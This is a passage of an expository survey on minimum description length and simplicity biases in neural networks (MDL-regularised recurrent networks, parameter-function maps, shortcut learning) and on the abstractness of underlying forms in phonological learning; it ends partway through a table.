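Pseudo-German illustrates the trade-off. Both the listing learner and the storing learner predict all eighteen words with certainty, so |D:H| is the same for both and only |H| matters. Suppose listing a second pronunciation takes 15 bits per stem and the rule that devoices final consonants takes 60 bits.

| Stems that alternate | Bits for listing second pronunciations | Bits for the rule |
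| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 75 | 60 |
| 20 | 300 | 60 |

The rule shortens the total description only when more than four stems alternate. Pseudo-German has only three such stems, so with these code lengths an MDL learner would list their pronunciations and store no underlying /bed/. Wang and Hayes's program arrived at /bed/ with the same three stems, but the researchers had supplied its constraints, so it did not have to encode a rule.

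The objective thus penalizes hidden structure but sets no fixed limit on it. With enough data to explain, a learner can adopt forms and rules that are very far from anything pronounced. The penalty depends on how long a structure takes to state, not how abstract it is. If every consonant takes the same number of bits to write down, storing /bed/ takes as many bits as storing /bet/. But the objective never favors hidden distinctions without observable consequences, such as two kinds of /t/ that behave identically, because they add bits and save none. Some models of phonological learning rely on this trade-off alone, without a separate limit on stored forms.

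The data term also penalizes rules that are too permissive. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) applies this to the old puzzle of how children learn what their language forbids, apparently without anyone correcting them. For example, English speakers say "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". A grammar that allows the contraction everywhere is shorter, but it assigns some probability to sentences that nobody says, so the sentences that people do say need slightly longer codes. As the child hears more of these sentences, the stricter grammar eventually saves more bits than it takes to state the restriction.

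Short hypotheses tend to generalise because there are few of them, an argument that doesn't require the world to be simple. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. A predictor that is wrong on at least a share ε of cases fits all n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that any such predictor of k bits or fewer fits them all is therefore at most 2ᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ, which becomes small once n is somewhat larger than k/ε. For example, about 900 examples are enough to be 95% sure that a rule of 60 bits or fewer that fits them all is wrong on at most 5% of new cases from the same source.

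But the bound holds for any code the learner fixes in advance, even one that makes the contrived f₂ shorter than f₁, so it doesn't help the learner choose the code.

### Counting the bits in a network

Applying the objective to a neural network requires a code for describing networks. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses a code from earlier work by some of the same researchers. The code gives the number of units, then each unit's type, activation function, bias and connections. It writes every weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign followed by the numerator and the denominator. To mark where a number ends, it first writes a one for each of the number's binary digits and then a zero. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, becomes 1110101.

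Under this code, the weight 0.1, or 1/10, takes 13 bits. The smaller weight 0.02234 takes 57 bits, because as a fraction it is 1117/50,000. Standard regularisation penalises 0.1 more than 0.02234. It adds a term to the training error to discourage a network from fitting accidents in its training data. In L1 regularisation, this term is the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by a strength λ that the engineer chooses. L2 regularisation uses the sum of their squares instead.

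| Weight | Fraction | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 127 | 127/1 | 127 | 16,129 | 19 |
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 0.02234 | 0.0005 | 57 |

L1 and L2 penalties depend on the size of a weight, not on the information in its digits. In principle, a network could store its entire training corpus in the digits of a single tiny weight and incur almost no penalty. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) concede that gradient descent would probably never reach such a weight. They worry more about a milder form of memorization, in which a network tunes its weights precisely to accidental frequencies in the training sample.

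Penalties on weight size can also work against a correct solution. In the same study, the researchers built an LSTM by hand. An LSTM is a common type of recurrent network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory from step to step. Theirs recognises aⁿbⁿ for every n by keeping a count in its memory. The gates that control what enters and stays in the memory must be almost completely open, or the count is gradually lost. Holding them open takes large weights, and the researchers chose 127. A weight of 127 has a short description but adds a very large L2 penalty.

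For comparison, they trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one, trained on strings with up to 21 a's, handled strings with up to 72 but failed at 73 because its count was slightly off. With an L2 strength of 0.1, the lowest penalised loss around the hand-built network was about 37,000, compared with 42 around the trained one. Under MDL, the hand-built network scored better, with 3,920 against 5,880.

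The hand-built network also had the lowest MDL score in its neighbourhood when its weights were moved in random directions. This is weaker evidence, since almost any random nudge turns a round weight into a long fraction. A wrong network with round weights would probably look like a minimum too.

An MDL objective also helps choose between functionally equivalent networks. The plain and skewed copying networks have the same outputs and so the same |D:H|, but the skewed one needs two more connections, whose weights of 10 and −10 take 13 bits each. However, differences that hardly matter can also change the bit count. When Abudy and colleagues trained one correct aⁿbⁿ network further by gradient descent without any penalty, the estimated code for its weights grew from 274 bits to 5,524, while its test performance barely changed. Most of the added bits must describe trailing digits that have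 almost no effect on the output. Yang and colleagues note that a two-part code requires choosing how precisely to state the weights, and that this choice itself affects the trade-off.

### Starting from a correct network

Abudy and colleagues tested whether different regularisers preserve a correct solution. They used six formal languages, each with exact rules and known probabilities:

- aⁿbⁿ, which requires a counter.
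- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which requires two counters.
- Dyck-1, the language of matched parentheses, which also requires a counter.
- Dyck-2, which mixes parentheses and square brackets. Here the network needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first.
- Arithmetic, with nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)).
- Toy English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

For each language, the researchers had a recurrent network that gives every next symbol its true probability. The networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 came from searches that minimised description length. The researchers or their predecessors had built the other three by hand.

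The first experiment added the correct network to a population of random ones in a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies networks with good scores, makes small random changes to the copies and discards networks with bad scores. It could change connections and activation functions as well as weights. In the second experiment, the population began as copies of the correct network, and only weights and biases could change. The third used gradient descent, starting from the weights of a correct network. It covered only aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1, because the correct networks for the other languages contain functions that gradient descent can't handle.

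The table shows how far each final network's average code length on test strings is from the theoretical optimum, which is 2.94 bits for aⁿbⁿ, as calculated above.

| Regulariser | aⁿbⁿ, full search | aⁿbⁿ, weights only | aⁿbⁿ, gradient descent | Toy English, full search | Toy English, weights only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description length | 0.1% | 0.1% | not run | 2.0% | 0.8% |
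| L1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 12.7% |
| L2 | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 21.0% | 39.3% |
| None | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 39.4% | 38.4% |

("None" in the genetic searches still had a ceiling on size, at three times the |H| of the correct network.)

The Toy English results clearly favour description length. With L1, L2 or no regulariser, the search moved to networks that fitted the training sentences better than the correct network did but fitted the test sentences much worse.

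The aⁿbⁿ results are harder to interpret. Strings with more than 20 a's make up less than 0.1% of the language's probability, so failing on all of them barely changes a network's score. The L1 network from the full search had a gap of only 0.2%, but it gave at least one correct symbol a probability of zero, which strictly speaking makes the code length infinite. The researchers replaced zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, which adds about 33 bits for each such mistake, so the size of some gaps depends on that choice.

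The MDL search did not always keep the correct network either. For Toy English, the full search replaced a correct network of 870 bits with one of 414 bits that fitted the training data equally well. The smaller network was better by the MDL objective, lowering the total description length from about 3,103 bits to 2,646, but it gave zero probability to something grammatical. A smaller network that is fully correct may exist, and with more training sentences, the missing knowledge might have saved more bits than it added.

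Abudy and colleagues claim that MDL selects perfect solutions independently of the optimisation algorithm, but their experiments support this only for genetic search. They could not run MDL with gradient descent, because |H| changes in discrete steps as the weights change, which leaves no slope to follow. They also tested L1 and L2 regularisation under gradient descent at only one strength, λ = 1, where an engineer would normally try several.

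Even perfect results in these experiments would show only that the objective preserves a correct solution once a search has it, not that learning finds the solution from an ordinary starting point.

### Finding a correct network from scratch

Researchers have applied description length to neural networks since the early 1990s, when Hinton and van Camp minimised the bits in a network's weights together with its error. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) used a genetic algorithm to minimise |H| + |D:H|, the bits needed to encode the network plus the bits needed to encode the data given the network. Each run started from random networks with no hidden units and evolved 125,000 networks for up to 25,000 generations.

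With only 100 training strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, the longest with 14 a's, the search found a network that made every predictable choice correctly on the next thousand lengths. With 500 strings, it found a network small enough for the researchers to prove that it works for every n. That network has a single hidden unit, whose value rises by one for each a and falls by one for each b. When the value returns to zero, the network predicts the end of the string. The count is not in the input, but including a counter in the network shortens the total description because it removes all uncertainty about where the b's stop.

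Minimizing description length also led the search to a network with only one counter for strings of the form aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, although these seem to require separate counts of a's and b's. The network counts every symbol other than c as one more c to come.

The best standard recurrent network reached 99.8% on aⁿbⁿ, but a network that always predicts another b and never the end would score about the same, because the test strings averaged about 500 b's. In binary addition, where no such shortcut exists, the MDL network was correct on all 62,500 test pairs, while the best standard network got 79.4% of the answers right.

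The search failed on Dyck-2. It ended with a network whose total description length was 148,497 bits, although the researchers had built one by hand that needed only 147,804. The objective correctly ranked the hand-built network as better, but the search never reached it. Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack may be useful only when it is complete, so no series of small improvements leads to it.

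### The choice of description language

The description length of a hypothesis depends on the language that describes it. Lan and colleagues use a code that adds no extra bits for a linear unit, four for a ReLU unit and eight for a unit that outputs only 0 or 1. They chose these values to match an intuitive idea of simplicity. They also chose to write weights as fractions, which makes 1/10 short even though its binary expansion never ends. A critic can therefore object that MDL only moves the inductive bias from the learner into the code.

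The usual reply is the invariance theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the theorem compares this length across programming languages. If A and B are two languages in which one can write any program, then for every object x

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where the constant c does not depend on x. The proof is simple. One writes, in A, an interpreter that runs programs written in B. Placing this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so c is the length of the interpreter.

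A fixed constant matters less as the data set grows, but on a small data set it can determine which description is shorter. Suppose a second description language makes the devoicing rule 1,000 bits longer but doesn't change the length of listing the pronunciations. The rule then shortens the total description only if more than 70 stems alternate, whereas the break-even point in the first language was four. A learner with a few dozen alternating stems would infer hidden forms with the first language and list pronunciations with the second. Hsu and colleagues, who use the theorem in their mathematical results, warn that the choice of language is still crucial for making learning feasible in practice.

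The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a code for networks of a fixed size, because such networks have limited memory and running time and so cannot run every program. Two recent lines of work connect networks to Kolmogorov complexity more closely.

One of them partly defends penalties on weight size. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that can repeat their layers as often as necessary and whose weights must be multiples of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. He proves that for functions f of growing complexity,

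min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where θ stands for the weights of a network that computes f and ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the L1 penalty for p = 1 and the L2 penalty for p = 2. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. With fixed precision, no weight can hold more than a few bits, so nobody can hide a corpus in one. Most of the information lies in which weights are not zero, and giving the position of one weight among N takes about log₂ N bits, which explains the logarithm.

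This doesn't contradict the aⁿbⁿ and Toy English results, which come from small networks whose weights could be any fraction. The theorem also concerns only the smallest possible penalty and leaves open whether training would reach it.

### Description-length objectives for transformers

The other line of work concerns transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and most other current language models. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a code for transformer weights can have a guarantee like that of the invariance theorem. They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if, for every limit R on running time and memory, its shortest total message for labels Y given inputs X is at most

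min over f of [K_R(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f)] + c.

Here K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f within the limit R, and c is the same for every data set. As the limits grow, the length of the shortest message comes within a constant of what any other two-part code could achieve. The transformer code can then exploit any regularity that some program can, with nearly the same description length.

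To prove that such codes exist, Shaw and colleagues show how to turn any program into transformer weights. Extra tokens in front of the input hold the program, and the other weights act as an interpreter that runs it. The code then describes the transformer in about as many bits as the program has, however many weights the transformer contains.

The researchers discuss the guarantee's limits. It holds only up to a constant and as resources grow, whereas real models and data sets are finite. It concerns how well the labels compress, and better compression doesn't necessarily improve performance on new data. It also describes the minimum of the objective, which a training run may not reach.

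They also constructed an asymptotically optimal objective that gradient descent can optimize. For each weight, Alice now sends a probability distribution over plausible values instead of an exact value. A wider distribution takes fewer bits to send, so she avoids using bits on digits that don't affect the output. Groups of weights share a prior distribution with several peaks, so weights that cluster around a few common values take few bits to send.

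Shaw and colleagues tried this objective on parity, the odd-or-even task that He and colleagues also used. Transformers trained in the usual way tend to fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on. All three networks in the table got every training example right.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
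| Random | Cross-entropy only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The objective differs by a factor of more than 3,000 between the good solution and the bad one, yet training from random weights did not get close to the good one, and the trained network's accuracy on longer sequences was not far above chance. To find the cause, the researchers studied a simpler case, a small network that had to copy its input. There the shared prior collapsed into a single broad peak, whereas the hand-made solution with a short description needed several narrow ones. The failure on parity therefore looks like a failure of search, as with Dyck-2. But one hand-made network on one task can't establish that every network with a short description generalises.

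All of these methods need a code for weights. Yang and colleagues study an alternative, prequential coding, which sends no weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on an architecture, its starting weights and a training procedure. Alice uses the untrained network's predictions to encode the first block of labels, then sends it to Bob. Both train on that block, and she uses the improved predictions to encode the next one. By the end, Bob can train the same final network himself.

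Suppose three blocks of labels take 100, 40 and 10 bits to encode, and the final network could have encoded all of them in 5. The difference of 145 bits is called the regret, and it replaces |H| as a measure of what the network had to learn. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between the regret and the gap between training and test performance. They measured the regret on ordinary training runs and did not train the networks to reduce it. The regret also depends on the agreed architecture, starting weights and training procedure, which together serve as the description language.

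## Simplicity preferences that arise without an explicit penalty

Engineers train most networks without penalising description length, yet the networks often generalise well. One explanation is that ordinary networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency towards functions with short descriptions, because of how their weights map to functions. If so, much of the bias exists before training begins.

### How weights translate into functions

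The explanation goes back to *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The parameter-function map assigns a function to each setting of the weights, and Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that far more settings produce simple functions than complex ones.

Even a single artificial neuron shows some of this preference for simplicity. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, the neuron has 27 possible settings, and there are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to a binary output.

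| Function | Settings that compute it |
| --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Each of eleven others, such as "x₁ and x₂" | 1 |
| Each of the last three, such as "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" | 0 |

When b is −1, for example, eight of the nine choices of weights give an output that is always 0. To compute "x₁ and x₂", b must be −1 and both weights must be 1.

Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same count by sampling, using a network with seven such inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. Seven inputs allow 128 combinations and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and recorded which function each draw produced. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one came up in roughly 1% of draws. Picking at random from all the functions would almost never produce it.

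The frequent functions were all simple. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, K(f) approximates its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Since this is only an upper limit, it means that no complex function can be common, but a simple function can still be rare. That leaves room for cases like parity, which has a short description although ordinary training often fails to find it.

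### What happens when the bias is weaker

The link between simplicity and probability doesn't show that the bias makes networks generalise. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it does by varying the strength of the bias while keeping the task the same.

They also used seven inputs, but their network had ten layers of 40 neurons. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a fixed order as a string of zeros and ones and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure. This measure comes from data compression and is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns. A function that always outputs 0 scores low, and one with random outputs scores high.

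The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f before training. The researchers changed this prior by varying σ_w, the spread of the random starting weights, from 1 to 8. This works for networks that use tanh, which squeezes each neuron's output into the range from −1 to 1. When the weights are large, a tanh network becomes chaotic: small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and random weights produce complex functions more often. With ReLU, the spread of the weights hardly affects the prior.

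The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on the test inputs, as the count by Ebtekar and colleagues implies. Networks with σ_w = 1 did much better on simple targets than networks with σ_w = 8. The σ_w = 1 networks most often learned a function somewhat simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

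The network with the weaker bias still favoured simple functions enormously. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. Suppose that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK). All the functions with complexity K then have a combined probability proportional to

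2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K).

If α is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely, which is close to the result at σ_w = 1. If α is 0.8, functions of 120 bits are together about a million times as likely as functions of 20 bits, so a slightly weaker bias can ruin generalisation.

Mingard and colleagues also tried a restriction bias, discarding every learned function whose complexity exceeded a ceiling. For the random learner, test errors increased steadily as the ceiling rose above the target's complexity. For the network with σ_w = 1, raising the ceiling made little difference, because the network rarely learned the complex functions that a higher ceiling allowed.

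After training on m random examples, the probability of a function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs should be roughly proportional to P(f)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where (1 − ε)ᵐ is again the function's chance of fitting all m examples. Suppose a simple function is 1,000 times as probable as the target before training but is wrong on 10% of inputs. After 64 examples the two are about equally probable, since 0.9⁶⁴ is about 1/850. An approximation based on this formula predicted the complexity of the learned functions fairly well, for both kinds of network and for training sets of different sizes.

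The evidence from images is less direct. On MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a larger σ_w also shifted the prior toward more complex functions and led to more test errors. But a larger σ_w can also change how training proceeds, and these networks were too big for the researchers to check the formula as they had for the Boolean ones.

### How much gradient descent contributes

If the parameter-function map explains most of the preference for simplicity, gradient descent should matter little to how well networks generalise. Peleg and Hein tested this in 2024 by drawing random weights until a network fitted all its training examples. The resulting networks generalised worse than ones trained by gradient descent, but the test used at most 32 training examples because the search soon becomes too slow with more. Later estimates, which used methods from molecular dynamics and much more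 data, instead supported the parameter-function map explanation.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied the range in between, using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, and they estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Gradient descent therefore seems to add a useful bias of its own when data are scarce, at least in small networks like these.

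A function can take up a lot of weight space and still fit the data poorly. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) describes a limiting case, "neural heat death", in which the function that always outputs zero dominates even though others may fit much better.

### When more data favour a different function

In the best code, a function that is 1,000 times less probable than another takes about 10 bits more to state. In this sense, the parameter-function map acts as a description language that comes with the architecture. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, develop a similar idea into a prediction about which features a network will use. They treat an ordinary network as if training chose the predictor p that minimises

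L(p) + N × D(p).

This is the two-part code averaged over possible data sets, without the bits that every predictor would need. The model's description length L(p) replaces |H|, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label needed when encoding with the predictor instead of the true probabilities. N is the number of training examples.

Suppose that a network has to tell water birds from land birds in photographs. Water in the background is an easy cue, and a predictor based on it might take 200 bits to state and lose 0.30 bits per label. A rule based on the bird's body might take 1,000 bits and lose 0.05. The totals are equal when

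200 + 0.30N = 1,000 + 0.05N,

which gives N = 800/0.25 = 3,200. The table adds a third predictor that also learns which camera took each picture and which birds that camera usually sees. It takes 5,000 bits and loses only 0.01 per label.

| Training examples | Background | Bird's body | Body and camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,050 | 5,010 |
| 3,200 | 1,160 | 1,160 | 5,032 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 1,500 | 5,100 |
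| 100,000 | 30,200 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,200 | 51,000 | 15,000 |

Below 3,200 examples, predicting from the background gives the shortest total description. Between 3,200 and 100,000 examples, predicting from the bird's body does, and above 100,000, using the camera does, despite the extra bits it needs. But the camera won't help with pictures from a new camera, so in this example the most widely applicable predictor, the bird's body, gives the shortest total only in the middle range. The same preference for short descriptions can lead a learner to use a surface cue when data are few, a more abstract rule when there are more, and complicated local cues when there are more still.

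### The coloured-digit experiments

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to decide whether each digit was 5 or higher. The images came from two artificial environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In Scenario A, three quarters of the images came from the first environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit's shape always gave the right answer but was harder to learn.

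In Scenario B, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so predictions based on shape could be right at most 85% of the time. Each image had a strip of 32 pixels along its right edge, showing one of 50 patterns reserved for its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment, and the environment and colour together determined every label, including the flipped ones.

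| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simpler predictor | Colour | Digit shape |
| More complex predictor | Digit shape | Colour with edge pattern |
| Best accuracy of each | 75% and 100% | 85% and 100% |
| Which one works in a new environment | Digit shape | Digit shape |

The researchers estimated the model description length for each predictor by training networks on versions of the data in which only one kind of feature was informative and measuring the regret from prequential coding. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. They then used these lengths to calculate the dataset size N at which the shortest total description should switch from one feature to another.

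They then trained new networks on the full mixture, with training sets of many sizes. To see what a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. Networks switched from colour to shape in Scenario A and from shape to the edge patterns in Scenario B. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations tested, and most predictions were close to the observed values. Making colour less reliable brought the first switch forward, and adding more edge patterns delayed the second. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

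Measuring a feature's difficulty by how fast networks learn it comes close to assuming the result, since networks can be expected to first use what they learn fastest. But the researchers measured each feature separately, and the measurements still predicted what happened when the features competed. The experiments used small networks and simple images. They also included a slight L2 penalty on the weights, so the preference did not arise entirely without an explicit penalty.

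Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data could sometimes keep a network on a robust rule. This would require knowing roughly how much data produces each of the two switches. They also suggest, without testing it, that pretraining lowers the model cost of complex rules because the network has already learned part of what those rules require.

### Shortcuts that more data can't remove

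Colour in Scenario A is a shortcut, an easy cue that predicts the training outputs but fails when conditions change. With more data, the more complex rule replaced it because colour was wrong on a quarter of the training images. If a shortcut predicts every training label, no bits are needed to correct its errors, and the more complex rule can never make up for the extra bits needed to describe it, however large N becomes.

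In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU network on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Either half was enough to predict the label during training, but the network relied entirely on the digits. When the researchers made the digits uninformative, its accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

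*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes the opposite preference for hard problems. If a task has puzzled engineers for decades, a very simple solution that seems to work is probably a shortcut, even if it does well on held-out data from the same source. The paper proposes using a small network to find what is suspiciously easy in a data set. The approach depends on the designer judging correctly that the real solution is complex.

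Architectures also differ in how strongly they favour easy features. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of fully connected layers. Each feature was the parity of about half the bits in a string, and the network had to learn which ones. Longer strings make a feature harder to learn, and random errors make it less predictive. Transformers handled the errors better but did poorly on long strings, whereas MLPs improved steadily on them as data increased.

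Paren takes this as evidence of a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. But his transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP and, unlike the MLP, was regularised with dropout and weight decay, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

Paren's results also complicate the idea that more data help a network learn complex rules. With a fixed number of training steps, adding new examples sometimes made transformers less accurate, even on the training set, because they learned more slowly. When Paren increased the number of steps along with the data, the transformers again learned harder features from larger training sets. The crossover describes which solution is best at each N, but a network may need much longer training to reach that solution.

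### Changing the bias through activation functions

A neuron applies an activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, to its weighted sum of inputs. Teney and colleagues varied this function to ask whether simplicity is always the right preference. They used a program to build new activation functions from short straight segments, with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop changed that function to improve performance on held-out examples. Each round started from new random weights, so the function had to be useful in more than one network.

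The new functions brought little improvement on ordinary image classification. When the search started from ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. ReLU's bias therefore seems to suit these tasks well.

Other tasks gave different results:

- When networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the new functions clearly improved accuracy. The better networks computed more complex functions, in the sense that their outputs rose and fell more along a path between two training images.
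- On 16 data sets in table form, MLPs generally did worse than decision trees. The new activation functions closed the gap, and a version with a separate function for each input column sometimes did better than the trees. Some of these data sets still favoured simple functions.
- On addition with remainders, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 27, networks learned about ten times faster than with ReLU.

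One activation function designed for 22 such arithmetic tasks together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

The researchers also designed two activation functions for the images that joined digits to photographs. One made networks rely more on the digits and the other made them rely more on the photographs, even though the training data and method were the same. But the program designed each function using held-out images in which only the desired half was informative, so the researchers had to know which cue was the shortcut before they could steer networks away from it. Even then, networks that trained for long enough went back to relying mainly on the digits.

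These networks were small MLPs, and Teney and colleagues leave open how much room for improvement larger architectures have. Models that forecast time series provide related evidence. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found that models which read many successive values as one unit favour slow trends over rapid changes. Chronos-Bolt, which reads 16 values at a time, was meant to improve on Chronos, which reads one, but Chronos is better at forecasting chaotic systems, where rapid changes matter. The two models also encode numbers differently and use different training losses, so the reading unit is only part of the explanation.

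### Unequal shares of the hidden layer

A simplicity bias can also affect representations when the network learns the complex function perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained an MLP on strings of 32 bits to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four other bits. The network learned both and made no mistakes on new strings.

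The researchers measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented each feature by predicting the activations from the feature's value and calculating the share of variance this explained. The easy feature explained far more of the variance than the hard one. When they plotted the hidden layer along its two main directions of variation, the strings fell into two groups that differed only in the easy feature.

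Suppose the easy feature moves the activations by 5 units either way along one direction, while the hard feature moves them by 1 unit either way along a perpendicular direction. The variances are 25 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for about 96% of the total variance. The network still represents both features, and each output can use the relevant direction. But anyone who judged the network by overall similarity would conclude that it represented little besides the easy feature.

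Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can also be represented in several ways, for instance through intermediate steps that involve only some of its bits. The gap disappeared when the researchers both trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of the relevant bits.

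The weaker representation still affected the output. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without a feature and added it to the activations for individual strings. This changed the network's answer for that feature but not for the other, unless the addition was very large. Changing the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller addition than changing it for the easy one.

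The bias toward easy features appeared in several architectures but not in every experiment. Transformers represented features more strongly when they had to report them earlier in a sequence. Some image networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, because it is the easiest feature to learn. But ResNets, whose connections can skip layers, represented shape most strongly in one set of experiments, and the preference changed again when the images and the number of answers changed. In MLPs, one combination of dropout and optimiser produced a slight preference for the hard feature by the end of training.

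A variable that is further from the observable data often takes more computation to derive, so it may account for only a small share of the network's activity. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, argues that studying representations remains useful because the prominent features influence behaviour. But Lampinen and colleagues could measure every way of representing the hard feature only because they had built the task and knew which bits mattered, and nobody has that knowledge for a network trained on natural data.

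## Direct limits on hidden forms in models of phonological learning

A description-length penalty discourages hidden structure but sets no hard limit on how far it may depart from the data. Phonologists, who study the sound patterns of languages, have argued since the 1960s about whether human learners have such a limit. Some recent work tests this directly by varying how abstract a stored form may be while keeping the rest of the learner the same.

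### The abstractness controversy

In *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968), Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle derived English words from underlying forms that could differ greatly from their pronunciations. For example, they stored "divine" as /diviːn/, with the vowel of "green", and used rules to change that vowel into the one speakers pronounce. Theodore Lightner gave Russian two underlying vowels that are never pronounced as such, to explain why certain vowels appear in some forms of a word and vanish in others.

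Paul Kiparsky, whose *How abstract is phonology?* also dates from 1968, was the most influential of the linguists who doubted that speakers learn such abstract forms. One of his arguments, which Wang and Hayes still find convincing, is that speakers never start pronouncing these forms again. If children stored Lightner's vowels, we would expect speakers of some Slavic dialect to start pronouncing them, but none have.

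Jonathan Kaye raised a related question in 1974 about how listeners recover underlying forms from surface forms. How easily they can do this depends on more than the distance between the two forms. In Catalan, the masculine of "good" is [bo], from /bon/, and the masculine of "holy" is [san], from /sant/. Most words like /bon/ lose their final [n], but speakers keep the [n] of /sant/ after dropping the [t]. The [n] in [san] is therefore a clue to the hidden consonant, and dropping it too would remove that clue.

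The controversy died down without being clearly resolved. Belth suggests in *Towards a Learning-Based Account of Underlying Forms* (2023) that the field moved on to other questions, and notes that some phonologists would rather do without underlying forms.

### A scale of permitted forms

In 1977, Michael Kenstowicz and Charles Kisseberth arranged the possible limits on a scale. They wanted to show that none of these limits holds, but they called their conclusion provisional until linguists knew more about what learners internalise. Because the conclusion was provisional, Wang and Hayes returned to the scale and implemented four of its levels.

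| Level | What an underlying form may be | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B″ | The pronunciation in one grammatical slot, which is the same for every stem | The feminine form of every Catalan adjective |
| C | Any one of the stem's pronunciations | The form without a suffix for some nouns, the form before a suffix for others |
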